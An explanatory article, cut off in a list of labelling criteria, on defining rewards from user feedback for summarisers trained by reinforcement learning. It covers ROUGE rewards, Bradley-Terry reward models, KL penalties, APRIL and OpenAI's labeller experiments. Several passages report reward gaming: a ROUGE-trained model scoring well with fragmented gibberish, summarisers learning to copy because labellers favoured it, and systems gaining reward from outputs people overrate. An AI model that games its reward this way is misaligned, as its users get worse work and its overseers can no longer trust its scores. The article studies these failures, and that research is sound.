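# Defining a reward from user feedback for summarisers trained by reinforcement learning, and why it is hard to specify what the user wants

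## How a summariser is trained on a reward

A summariser is a program that writes a shorter version of a document, keeping its main content. Most summarisers today are large language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability that it writes a particular summary of a document is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in that summary.

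Developers can train a summariser by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a number for each, and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. The number is called the reward, and the model being trained is usually called the policy. The reward is the only part of the method that represents a good summary, so somebody has to turn what readers want into that number. In practice the reward is always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what readers want. Over the past decade or so, researchers have built it from word overlap with human-written summaries, questions to a single reader, comparisons by hired labellers, and the reactions of people using a product. Some now build a separate reward for each reader.

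### Why imitation falls short

A simpler way to train a summariser is to collect documents with human-written summaries, called reference summaries, and have the model predict those summaries token by token. The penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so training raises the probability of each token in the reference summary. Most systems begin this way, and reinforcement learning then starts from the resulting model.

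In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected that this penalty does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Suppose the reference summary reads "The company cut 400 jobs", and each word or figure counts as one token. A model that splits its probability evenly between "cut" and "shed" incurs a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, at that word. It would incur the same penalty for splitting its probability evenly between "400" and "4,000", although it would then misreport the layoffs half the time.

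They also objected that imitation trains the model to copy every summary in the collection, including careless ones. Their other objection was that the model always continues from words a person wrote during training, but from its own words in use, so an early mistake can lead it to produce text unlike anything it trained on. Lambert (2025) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that imitation gives the model one specific response to copy, while training on feedback also provides information about which responses are worse.

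### Write, score, adjust

In reinforcement learning, the summariser receives a document and writes a summary, with some randomness so that repeated attempts differ. A scoring function gives the summary a number. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make summaries that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, each time with the updated model and a new batch of documents.

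Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat, which switches a heater on or off, changing the room's temperature, and receives a reward at every step. Summarising is simpler in one way, since a summary doesn't affect which document comes next. But the summariser receives only one reward, for the whole text. A summary with an excellent first sentence and an invented second one gets a single score, so training needs many attempts to separate the words that raised the score from those that lowered it.

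The reward is also easy to write down for a thermostat, or for a mathematics problem with a known answer. Developers now do a good deal of reinforcement learning on tasks like the latter, where a program can check the result. A summary has no known answer to check against, so people have to judge it, and they are far too slow to judge every attempt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran their training for two million attempts and had about 60,000 human judgements for each summarising task.

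People cannot judge every summary produced during training, so a second model, called a reward model, learns from human judgements to predict how people would judge a new summary. It then scores the summaries that no person will read. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the summariser directly on the human judgements. Lambert presents direct preference optimisation as another way to pursue the same objective, so problems with the judgements also affect it.

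### Two readers of one article

For example, an article might report a company's layoffs, its profits and a product recall, while the summary has room for only two of the three. An employee of the company values the layoffs at 5, the profits at 1 and the recall at 3. An investor values the layoffs at 1, the profits at 5 and the recall at 3. If a summary's score is the sum of the values of the items it includes, the three possible summaries score as follows.

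| The summary covers | Worth to the employee | Worth to the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and recall | 8 | 4 |
| Profits and recall | 4 | 8 |
| Layoffs and profits | 6 | 6 |

All three summaries could be accurate, fluent and equally long, yet the best one for the employee is the worst for the investor, and vice versa. The right summary depends on who is reading, so a scoring function that takes only the article and the summary as input cannot identify it.

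The developer also cannot see these figures. Neither reader has written down a 5, a 1 and a 3, and probably neither could. Most often the developer observes nothing, and otherwise only a click or a choice between two texts.

### From a reader's values to a trained summariser

A reader's values determine which of two summaries they would prefer, and that preference shapes the feedback they give. Developers fit a reward model to the feedback, then train the summariser on the reward model's scores. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the method's failures by the last three stages: collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising against it.

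Each step can lose information about what the user wants. A preference doesn't show how much she values each item or why. The employee picks layoffs and recall over layoffs and profits, and would do the same if the recall were worth 30 to her instead of 3. Her feedback may not match her preferences if she judges in haste or leaves some of them unreported. The reward model may then predict badly for kinds of summary that nobody judged. Stiennon and colleagues attribute its imperfections to limited capacity and to a small set of comparisons drawn from a narrow range of summaries. Finally, training searches for summaries with high scores, and some of those it finds will be ones that the reward model overrates.

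Casper and colleagues regard one version of this last failure as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within the method can fully remove it. The reward model learns from people's approval, so a trained system can gain reward whenever people would rate an output as better than it is. A better reward model does not help, because it would predict this mistaken approval more accurately.

### Turning choices into numbers

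Why ask for comparisons at all, when a reader could give each summary a mark out of ten? In early experiments Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. A comparison yields only a winner, though, and reinforcement learning needs a number for each summary. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests:

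P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of summaries A and B. If the rewards are equal, each summary has a 50% chance of being chosen. The summary with the higher reward has about a 73% chance if the difference is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 98% if it is 4. If the points in the table above were rewards on this scale, the employee would choose layoffs and recall over layoffs and profits in roughly seven out of eight comparisons.

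*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of noisy choice, which can explain why a person sometimes picks the summary with the lower reward. In this model, the rewards are fixed, but each time she compares two summaries, she perceives each reward with a random error and picks the summary whose reward seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

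To fit a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the model scores both summaries, and the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. If the model scored summary A 1 point higher than summary B and the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31. Training lowers the total penalty over all the comparisons.

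Only differences between rewards matter in the formula, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, and developers have to fix the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the reference summaries averaged 0. A reward of 3 therefore means that a summary should beat an average reference summary, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough for a given reader. The size of a difference depends only on how often people choose one summary over the other. A split of 73 to 27 becomes a difference of 1, whether it comes from one person who wavers or from a crowd of people who are each quite certain. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, accordingly gives each annotator their own unobserved reward, while standard training fits one reward to everybody's comparisons, which will cause problems for the employee and the investor.

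### Keeping the summariser near its starting point

The summariser seldom trains on the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from:

R = r − β log(π / π_start)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score for a summary, π is the probability that the summariser being trained gives to that summary, and π_start is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward. It is called the KL penalty because the average of the logarithm over everything the trained summariser writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from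 another.

Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the KL penalty. It discourages the summariser from producing only one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be accurate.

A larger β holds the summariser closer to its starting model. Zeng and colleagues show that the distribution that does best under the penalised reward gives each summary its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes the three summaries of the company article equally often, and the reward is the employee's score. With β at 10, the trained summariser writes the employee's favourite, layoffs and recall, 40% of the time, layoffs and profits 33%, and profits and recall 27%. With β at 2, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. With β at 0.5, the favourite's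 share is 98%.

That is excellent for the employee, but an investor using the same summariser would get her worst summary 98 times in 100. The penalty would only have slowed the drift towards this result, because it measures how far the summariser has moved from its starting point and contains no information about what anyone wants.

### Labellers and users, explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback comes from two groups of people. Users (or readers) are the people the summariser writes for. Labellers are paid to judge summaries meant for other people, following written instructions. Labellers can compare two summaries side by side and must give an answer every time, so their judgements are plentiful and well suited to the Bradley-Terry formula. Users usually see only one summary and don't judge it, but they know what they wanted it for.

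User feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives deliberately, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two texts. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from behaviour, such as rephrasing a request, copying a passage or leaving. Papers use these terms differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply as an implicit signal, but it is explicit by the definition above because users have to press and hold the message to leave one. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation feeds, found that people consciously adjust what they click and watch to steer what the system shows them next, so behaviour can be deliberate feedback too.

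Giving explicit feedback takes effort, and asking for it can disrupt the conversation, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out. Behavioural data is plentiful and requires no extra effort from the user. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid crowd workers as they read a chatbot's answers, and found that this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. This is a real improvement, though the initial accuracy was low and the group was small.

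User behaviour is hard to interpret as feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying. People often copy a useful answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it, so the absence of copying is not evidence that a reply was bad. Summaries have the same problem. An employee who closes the layoffs-and-recall summary after learning what she needed produces the same record as an investor who closes it in irritation.

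Labellers avoid that ambiguity by saying which summary they prefer, but their preference may not be the user's. A labeller comparing summaries of the company article is probably neither an employee nor an investor, and has to rely on the instructions to decide what is important. In the 2020 OpenAI experiment, the researchers defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired labellers to apply that definition. Ziegler and colleagues, who had used paid labellers both to train and to test their system, warned that a good result in such a test shows only that the system has fitted the labellers' judgements, not that those judgements "capture what we really care about".

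## Word overlap and questions to a single reader, up to 2020

Before developers had large collections of human judgements, they usually rewarded summarisers with ROUGE, a family of scores based on how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries automatically.

### How ROUGE scores a summary

In its simplest form, ROUGE-1 is the fraction of words in the reference summary that also appear in the new summary. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, even with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the reference summary.

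Suppose again that the reference summary reads "The company cut 400 jobs", which has five words and four adjacent pairs.

| New summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company shed 400 jobs | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| The company cut 4,000 jobs | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 400 jobs cut the company | 5/5 = 1.0 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The first summary is accurate and the second is wrong by a factor of ten, but they score the same on all three of these versions. The third is nonsense, yet it has a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

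A summariser could raise these scores just by writing more, so many papers report a version that also depends on the share of the new summary's words that occur in the reference summary. That version gives the same scores here because every text has five words. Papers often multiply the scores by 100.

ROUGE is attractive as a reward because a program can score every summary produced in training with little computation, provided that each document has a reference summary. Large collections of documents with reference summaries already existed, such as CNN/Daily Mail, which has about 287,000 news articles with summaries for training. Reinforcement learning also suits ROUGE. The score depends on whole words, so it doesn't change smoothly as the model's parameters change, and ordinary training methods can't optimise it directly. Reinforcement learning can, because it requires only the score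 itself.

However, the reference summary also determines which content counts as important. If it covers the company's profits and the product recall, a summary of the layoffs and the recall gets a much lower overlap score, although the employee would like it best.

### What happened when ROUGE was the reward

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three ways of training one summariser. The first trained it to imitate the reference summaries. The second started from the imitation-trained model and used ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling each token from its predicted probabilities, and another by always taking the most probable token. Training made the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L was higher than the other summary's, and less likely if it was lower. The third added the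 imitation penalty to this objective, because Paulus and colleagues expected imitation to keep the text natural.

They then took 100 test articles from CNN/Daily Mail and had five crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 10 for how well written it was and for how well it captured the important parts of the article.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
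| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the ROUGE reward had the highest scores and the worst ratings on both questions. Its summaries often ended in fragments. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ended "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but had a ROUGE-1 of 50, compared with 42 for the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

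The best evidence for ROUGE is in the third row of the table, where combining the ROUGE reward with imitation led to slightly better ratings than imitation alone. The reward therefore does contain some information about quality. Imitation seems to have worked like the KL penalty, keeping the summariser close to ordinary writing while the reward pulled it away. But it didn't ensure that the summaries were true. In the Button example, the model trained on both objectives wrote that he had been somebody's team-mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain", which is not in the article. OpenAI later ran its own test of optimising ROUGE, which belongs with the other experiments on over-optimising a reward.

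### Learning the reward from 2,500 rated summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) explain why ROUGE, which researchers had relied on for over a decade, can mislead a summariser in training. Averaged over many articles, ROUGE ranks summarising systems fairly reliably, because errors on single summaries cancel out. But reinforcement learning uses each summary's score separately, and ROUGE is a weak measure of a single summary's quality. The results of Paulus and colleagues suggest that even the averages become unreliable once a system has trained on ROUGE, since the system with the highest average was the one people liked least.

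Böhm and colleagues measured the weakness using existing ratings of summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Each article had five summaries, four by machines and one by a person. Five crowd workers had rated each of the 2,500 summaries for overall quality on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the average rating was 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L had slightly lower correlations.

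The researchers also called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two of its five. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 classed as good met this definition, and ROUGE-1 missed 57% of those that did. For each of the other eleven automatic scores they tried, at most half of the summaries classed as good met the definition.

They then trained a reward model on the ratings. BERT, a pretrained language model that they left unchanged, turned the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small neural network on top converted these into a reward without using a reference summary. They fitted the network in two ways. One made it predict the average rating directly. The other split the five summaries of each article into up to ten pairs and applied the Bradley-Terry formula, treating the higher-rated summary as the winner. The pairs worked slightly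 better, with a rank correlation of 0.505 against 0.487 on articles that the network had not trained on. With pairs, the reward model was clearly better than ROUGE but still far from reliable, since 56% of the summaries it picked out were good and it missed 39% of the good ones.

People rated summaries higher when the system was trained on the learned reward than when it was trained on ROUGE. In the more direct of two tests, Böhm and colleagues took a system that picks out sentences and then rewrites them, and trained the sentence-picking part on either ROUGE or the learned reward. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE. The learned reward's summary was rated higher for 15 articles, and the ROUGE summary for 3. The learned reward led to a lower ROUGE-1 score, 39.2 against 40.9. In the other test,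 five people compared three systems that only copy sentences from the article. The system trained on the learned reward averaged 2.52, and two trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66. The system that averaged 1.66 had the highest ROUGE scores of the three, perhaps because its summaries were longer.

Both tests were small, but their results agree. They also show that a reward can only improve the parts of a system that it trains. One article reported that the boxer Mayweather had been late and that his opponent Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The rewriting part of the system probably made the mistake, and the reward had no influence on that part.

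The learned reward still predicts an average over crowd workers. If half of them had rated the summaries as employees and half as investors, the one covering both layoffs and profits might have scored highest, even though neither group would have liked it best. Some researchers had already tried to avoid this problem by asking the individual reader questions.

### Asking one reader

*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) describes an early system of this kind, which P.V.S. and Meyer published in 2017. It summarised a group of news articles on one topic by selecting sentences from them. The user read candidate summaries and marked the important bigrams (pairs of adjacent words), and the system looked for sentences that covered as many of these as possible. In simulations, it came close to the best achievable result in ten rounds, but this took up to 350 marked bigrams, and the simulated user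 never made a mistake.

Comparing two summaries takes less work than marking words, but each answer gives only one bit of information. An earlier method, Structured Prediction from Partial Information (SPPI), learned from comparisons in tasks such as translation and needed at least hundreds of thousands of them. Gao and colleagues attributed this partly to SPPI using each answer for one small update and then discarding it. Their system, APRIL, was designed to work with 10 or 100 answers. It deals with one topic and one reader at a time, in four steps.

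APRIL first chooses a pair of summaries to show the reader from thousands of candidates, which it builds in advance by picking sentences at random from the articles, up to 100 words per summary. The 2018 version shows the candidates whose estimated quality is most uncertain. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) found that choosing candidates as different from each other as possible worked about as well. In this version, each question compares one new summary with one from the previous question, so answering ten questions means reading eleven summaries instead of twenty.

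Second, the reader says which of the two summaries is better.

Third, APRIL learns a ranking of all the candidates. It represents each summary as 200 numbers based on the bigrams it contains, gives each number a weight, and fits the weights to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. Ten answers are far too few to determine 200 weights, so APRIL mixes the result with a ready-made score:

score = (1 − β) × ready-made score + β × learned score

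The ready-made score rewards covering the source articles without repetition and uses no information about the reader. The 2019 version sets β to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. In 2018, β was 0.3 with 10 questions and 0.7 with 100. With only 10 questions and no ready-made score, none of the methods for choosing questions in the 2018 experiments beat a system that asked none.

Fourth, APRIL uses reinforcement learning to search for the best summary. The summariser starts with an empty draft and adds one sentence at a time until it chooses to stop. It then receives a reward based on the summary's place in the learned ranking. In the 2018 version, a summary that ranks above 8,000 of 10,000 candidates earns 0.8. Scoring a summary requires no further questions to the reader, so the summariser can train on 3,000 to 5,000 attempts using ten answers from the reader.

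Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, tried to choose better questions. The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate only a single estimated value, so the 2018 version of APRIL treats a candidate with a middling value as uncertain and may keep asking about it, even if the reader has already judged it many times. Simpson and colleagues used a model that estimates both a value and a margin of error for each candidate. Their system asks the reader about the candidate with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it might beat the current best, counting zero whenever it doesn't.

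For example, suppose the current best summary has an estimated value of 5. A rival is also estimated at 5, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement is about 0.40. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, it falls to 0.04, since there is little left to learn. For a rival estimated at 3, with a standard deviation of 1, it is less than 0.01, so the system doesn't ask about that rival, although its value is as uncertain as the first rival's. This makes sense for a summariser, because the reader only wants the best summary and doesn't care how the bad ones are ranked.

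On a related task, choosing the best answer to a question from an online forum, the method picked the right answer 25% more often on average than the next-best method after ten rounds. For summaries, Simpson and colleagues report an improvement over earlier interactive systems, including APRIL. They illustrate it with two summaries of news about Chinese dissidents, each made after 100 answers. Theirs covers more of the events in an expert's summary, but that doesn't show whether a particular reader wanted those events.

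### Simulated readers

Most of the "users" in the APRIL experiments were programs. In 2018, the program that answered the questions had a hidden score for each summary:

U = ROUGE-1/0.47 + ROUGE-2/0.22 + ROUGE-SU4/0.18

ROUGE-SU4 counts single words and pairs of words that may have a few other words between them. The divisors are close to the highest values a summary made of copied sentences could reach, so the best possible summary scores about 3.

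Gao and colleagues simulated three kinds of reader. The first was perfect and always chose the summary with the higher U. The second chose at random in 10% or 30% of cases and was otherwise perfect. The third made more mistakes when two summaries were close in quality. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in reward replaced by the difference in U divided by a constant m. A larger m means a noisier reader.

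On the 2004 set of news topics from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a standard test collection, APRIL's summaries scored 0.372 on ROUGE-1 before any questions. The score rose to 0.410 after ten perfect answers and 0.415 after 100. With the noisiest simulated reader, it rose to 0.388 after ten answers and 0.391 after 100. The learned ranking also improved much less when the answers were noisy. Its rank correlation with U was 0.30 before any questions, 0.59 after 100 perfect answers and 0.33 after 100 answers from the noisiest reader.

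These results show that APRIL can partly recover a hidden score from a few comparisons, which is an achievement given how many SPPI needed. But both the hidden score and the measure of success were ROUGE, so a system could do very well in this test without capturing anything a person wants. The test also ignores differences between readers, which are the reason for asking an individual reader. The program computes U from the topic's reference summaries, so it would give a simulated employee and a simulated investor exactly the same preferences.

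Gao and colleagues justified using ROUGE to simulate readers by citing Markus Zopf's earlier finding that people's preferences between summaries correlate highly with it. A year later, Böhm and colleagues, three of whom had also written the APRIL paper, found correlations of around 0.3 between ROUGE and people's judgements. The two findings come from different data, and CNN/Daily Mail has only one reference summary per article while the DUC topics have several, but the lower figure still makes ROUGE a doubtful substitute for a reader. Simulation is easier to justify on practical grounds, because Gao and colleagues' 2019 study compared 56 ways of weighting the rules for choosing questions, with three question budgets, which is too many trials for volunteers.

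### What real readers chose

The 2018 paper also reports a test with seven people, who saw summaries of three topics and preferred APRIL's to SPPI's every time. But both systems had made those summaries from the perfect simulated reader's answers, so the test doesn't show whether APRIL can learn from a person.

In 2019, Gao and colleagues had 12 people at their university each compare ten pairs of summaries and pick the summary in each pair with more important information. A comparison took 43 seconds on average, while marking the important bigrams in a single summary took 102 seconds. People rated comparing at 3.8 out of 5 for ease of use, and marking at 2.4.

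The researchers also measured how reliable the answers were, defined as how often people agreed with the ROUGE-based score. People agreed with it more often when the two summaries' scores were further apart. In one pair with a large difference, all 12 people rejected the lower-scoring summary, which was partly made up of radio and television listings. In another pair with close scores, 7 of the 12 chose the higher-scoring summary.

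Gao and colleagues fitted the noisy-reader formula to these answers, with U on a scale from 0 to 10, and got an m of 2.14. A reader simulated this way picks the higher-scoring summary about 61% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 91% when they differ by 5. That matches the group's behaviour fairly well, but the formula treats every disagreement with ROUGE as a mistake. The five people who chose the other summary may have misjudged it or wanted something different. It is impossible to tell which from the data, because each person saw each pair once.

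In the most relevant experiment, seven people each answered ten questions on each of three topics, then chose between a summary APRIL had made from their answers and one it had made without any answers. Six of the seven preferred the summary based on their answers for the first topic, five for the second and four for the third. That is 15 choices out of 21, and random choices would produce a result at least that high about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that ten answers help, but the group was small and everyone in it came from one university.

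On the third topic, the life and death of John Lennon, the summaries based on people's answers scored an average of 0.75 points lower on the ROUGE-based measure than those made without questions, which would have counted as a failure in a simulation. Four of the seven people still preferred them, and Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between ROUGE and real judgements.

They compared APRIL with SPPI again, using summaries made from real people's answers. Judges preferred APRIL's summaries in 82% and 75% of comparisons for two of the topics and were evenly split on the third. But the judges were mostly looking at summaries fitted to somebody else's answers, so their preferences reflect general quality and don't show whether a summary suited the person it was made for.

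### The cost of asking, and a later system

At 43 seconds per comparison, ten questions take about seven minutes and 100 take more than an hour. APRIL may be somewhat faster, since only one summary in each pair is new. A topic in the 2004 DUC set consists of ten articles totalling nearly 6,000 words, which most people could read in about 25 minutes. So answering ten questions can save a reader time, but answering 100 would take longer than reading the articles. APRIL also starts from nothing on each new topic, whereas later work on a separate reward for each reader aims to apply what is learned from one document to another.

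Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak (2024), in *SumRecom*, raise the same objection to comparing whole summaries. Their system asks about concepts instead, for example whether the reader cares more about "cancer treatment" or "cancer symptoms". It uses the answers to rank the concepts, then builds a pool of summaries from sentences that contain the highly ranked ones. A second set of judgements, about whole summaries, provides the reward for reinforcement learning. To spare the reader this work, the second set is meant to come from an expert who knows the reader's answers.

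The main experiments simulated both the reader and the expert. The simulated reader gave the highest value to concepts that appear in the reference summaries. The expert's score was 0.8 × ROUGE-1 + 0.5 × ROUGE-2 − 0.25 × redundancy, where redundancy is how much a summary's sentences repeat one another. The model that had to learn this score received ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 among its inputs, so most of the score was already in its inputs. The reported results also need some caution because SumRecom's ROUGE-1 on the 2002 DUC topics is 0.372 in one table and 0.572 in two others.

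Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak also hired 15 crowd workers, who compared concepts for several topics and then chose between five summaries, one made from their answers and four general ones. They picked their own summary 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and rated it 8.2 out of 10 on average. Answering a question about concepts took them 13 seconds, less than half the time they needed to compare two summaries. These choices and ratings are more encouraging than the ROUGE scores because the same people gave the answers and judged the summaries. But the strength of this evidence depends on how good the four general summaries were, and the paper doesn't say how they were made.

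## Comparisons by hired labellers, 2019 to 2020

APRIL's ten answers helped with one topic for one reader. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues instead paid people to choose between summaries tens of thousands of times, and used those choices to train a reward model that could score a summary of any article. Six of these researchers then worked with Stiennon and colleagues on a larger experiment in 2020, intended to fix what had gone wrong in 2019.

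### Picking the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise CNN/Daily Mail news articles and Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Labellers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of each text, so they didn't have to reread the text to compare each pair of summaries.

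The reward model learned from these choices through an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that a labeller picks a summary is the exponential of its reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four rewards. If one summary has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the labeller has a 48% chance of picking it.

Ziegler and colleagues collected choices online, meaning while the summariser was training, to keep the reward model accurate as the summariser changed. Labellers received summaries from the summariser's latest version, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the choices collected so far. Labellers had answered three quarters of the questions planned for the training period by its halfway point. In a later test, labellers preferred the resulting summariser to one trained without online collection for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news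 articles.

The instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that included information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 examples of their own choices.

To test the summariser, Ziegler and colleagues had three labellers judge each text and counted the majority's choice. The table shows how often the summariser trained on 60,000 choices won.

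| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 96% | 91% |
| A model trained to imitate reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The labellers almost always preferred the summariser's output to the human-written reference summaries, which Ziegler and colleagues found worrying. The labellers also slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the summariser's output.

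Ziegler and colleagues found that the summariser had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words in 28% of cases, but in only 0.2% of cases when the post began with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay". The starting model also skipped these openings, so the summariser may not have learned to do so from the labellers.

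### Why the labellers favoured copying

Copying from the source makes it easy to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries themselves, and found that 26 and 29 of them, respectively, made only statements the source supported. For the model trained by imitation, the figures were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names or mixed up sentences. The researchers told labellers to penalise invented information but didn't mention copying. The starting model sometimes copied, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post announcing the work, acknowledged that the labellers' preferences "did not always match our own".

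Accuracy doesn't fully explain why the labellers preferred copied sentences to reference summaries. They chose the first three sentences over the reference summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Checking whether a sentence comes from the text is much quicker than deciding whether it is important, so labellers who relied mainly on the first check could work faster.

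The agreement rates are consistent with this explanation. Two researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time, two labellers did so 46% of the time, and a researcher and a labeller did so 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for a researcher and a labeller, but the detailed results in its appendix give 38%.) Labellers seem to have agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as they would if many used the same shortcut, but the gap could be much smaller given the margins of error.

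Online collection made poor labelling harder to catch. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and removed freelancers who answered them badly. But this would not catch a shortcut that the trusted labellers used too. The test questions also used summaries from the starting model, so they became less like the real questions as the summariser changed. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

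Comparing summaries was difficult even for a careful labeller, because all four might be flawed in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe or correct a summary's problems instead. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst can probably still agree that both problems are real.

Some of the reference summaries were also poor. One Reddit user summarised a long post about a singer as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a labeller could reasonably prefer almost any sentence from the post. Stiennon and colleagues later found similar problems with the news summaries. In 20 of the 143 comparisons they examined between a reference summary and the first three sentences of an article, their own labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of those 20, the reference summary left out a key point,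 often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in ten it contained information that wasn't in the article. So the labellers in 2019 probably preferred copied sentences partly out of haste and partly out of fair judgement.

### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and trained them only on Reddit posts. News articles were less useful for the experiment because copying an article's first few sentences already gave good results.

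The researchers started with about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts on certain sensitive topics and posts from parts of Reddit that a general reader might not understand. They also kept only posts whose reference summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long, because the shortest summaries were usually poor and differences in length could distort the comparisons. About two thirds of the remaining 123,169 posts were about relationships, so the typical post described a personal problem and usually asked for advice.

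The summariser first learned to imitate the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues then trained it on human feedback in three steps.

1. They collected several summaries of each post, from sources including the current summariser, earlier models and the original poster. A labeller read the post and said which of two summaries was better.
2. They trained a reward model on these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
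3. They trained the summariser to raise the reward model's score, minus the KL penalty. It wrote a million summaries in this step, and the reward model did not change.

The researchers repeated versions of this process several times. They trained the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on the full set of 64,832. New batches included summaries from newer summarisers, so the comparisons still covered the kinds of text that training produced. But the researchers now had time to check the labellers' work between batches.

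### How the researchers defined a good summary

Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible, "according to our judgments". They considered a summary good if it faithfully conveyed the post to somebody who would read only the summary. They hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

The instructions turned this into six criteria, in rough order of importance:

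- **Essence:** whether the summary represents the post well
- **Clarity:** whether it is easy to read and expresses ideas clearly
- **Accuracy:** whether it contains the same information as the post
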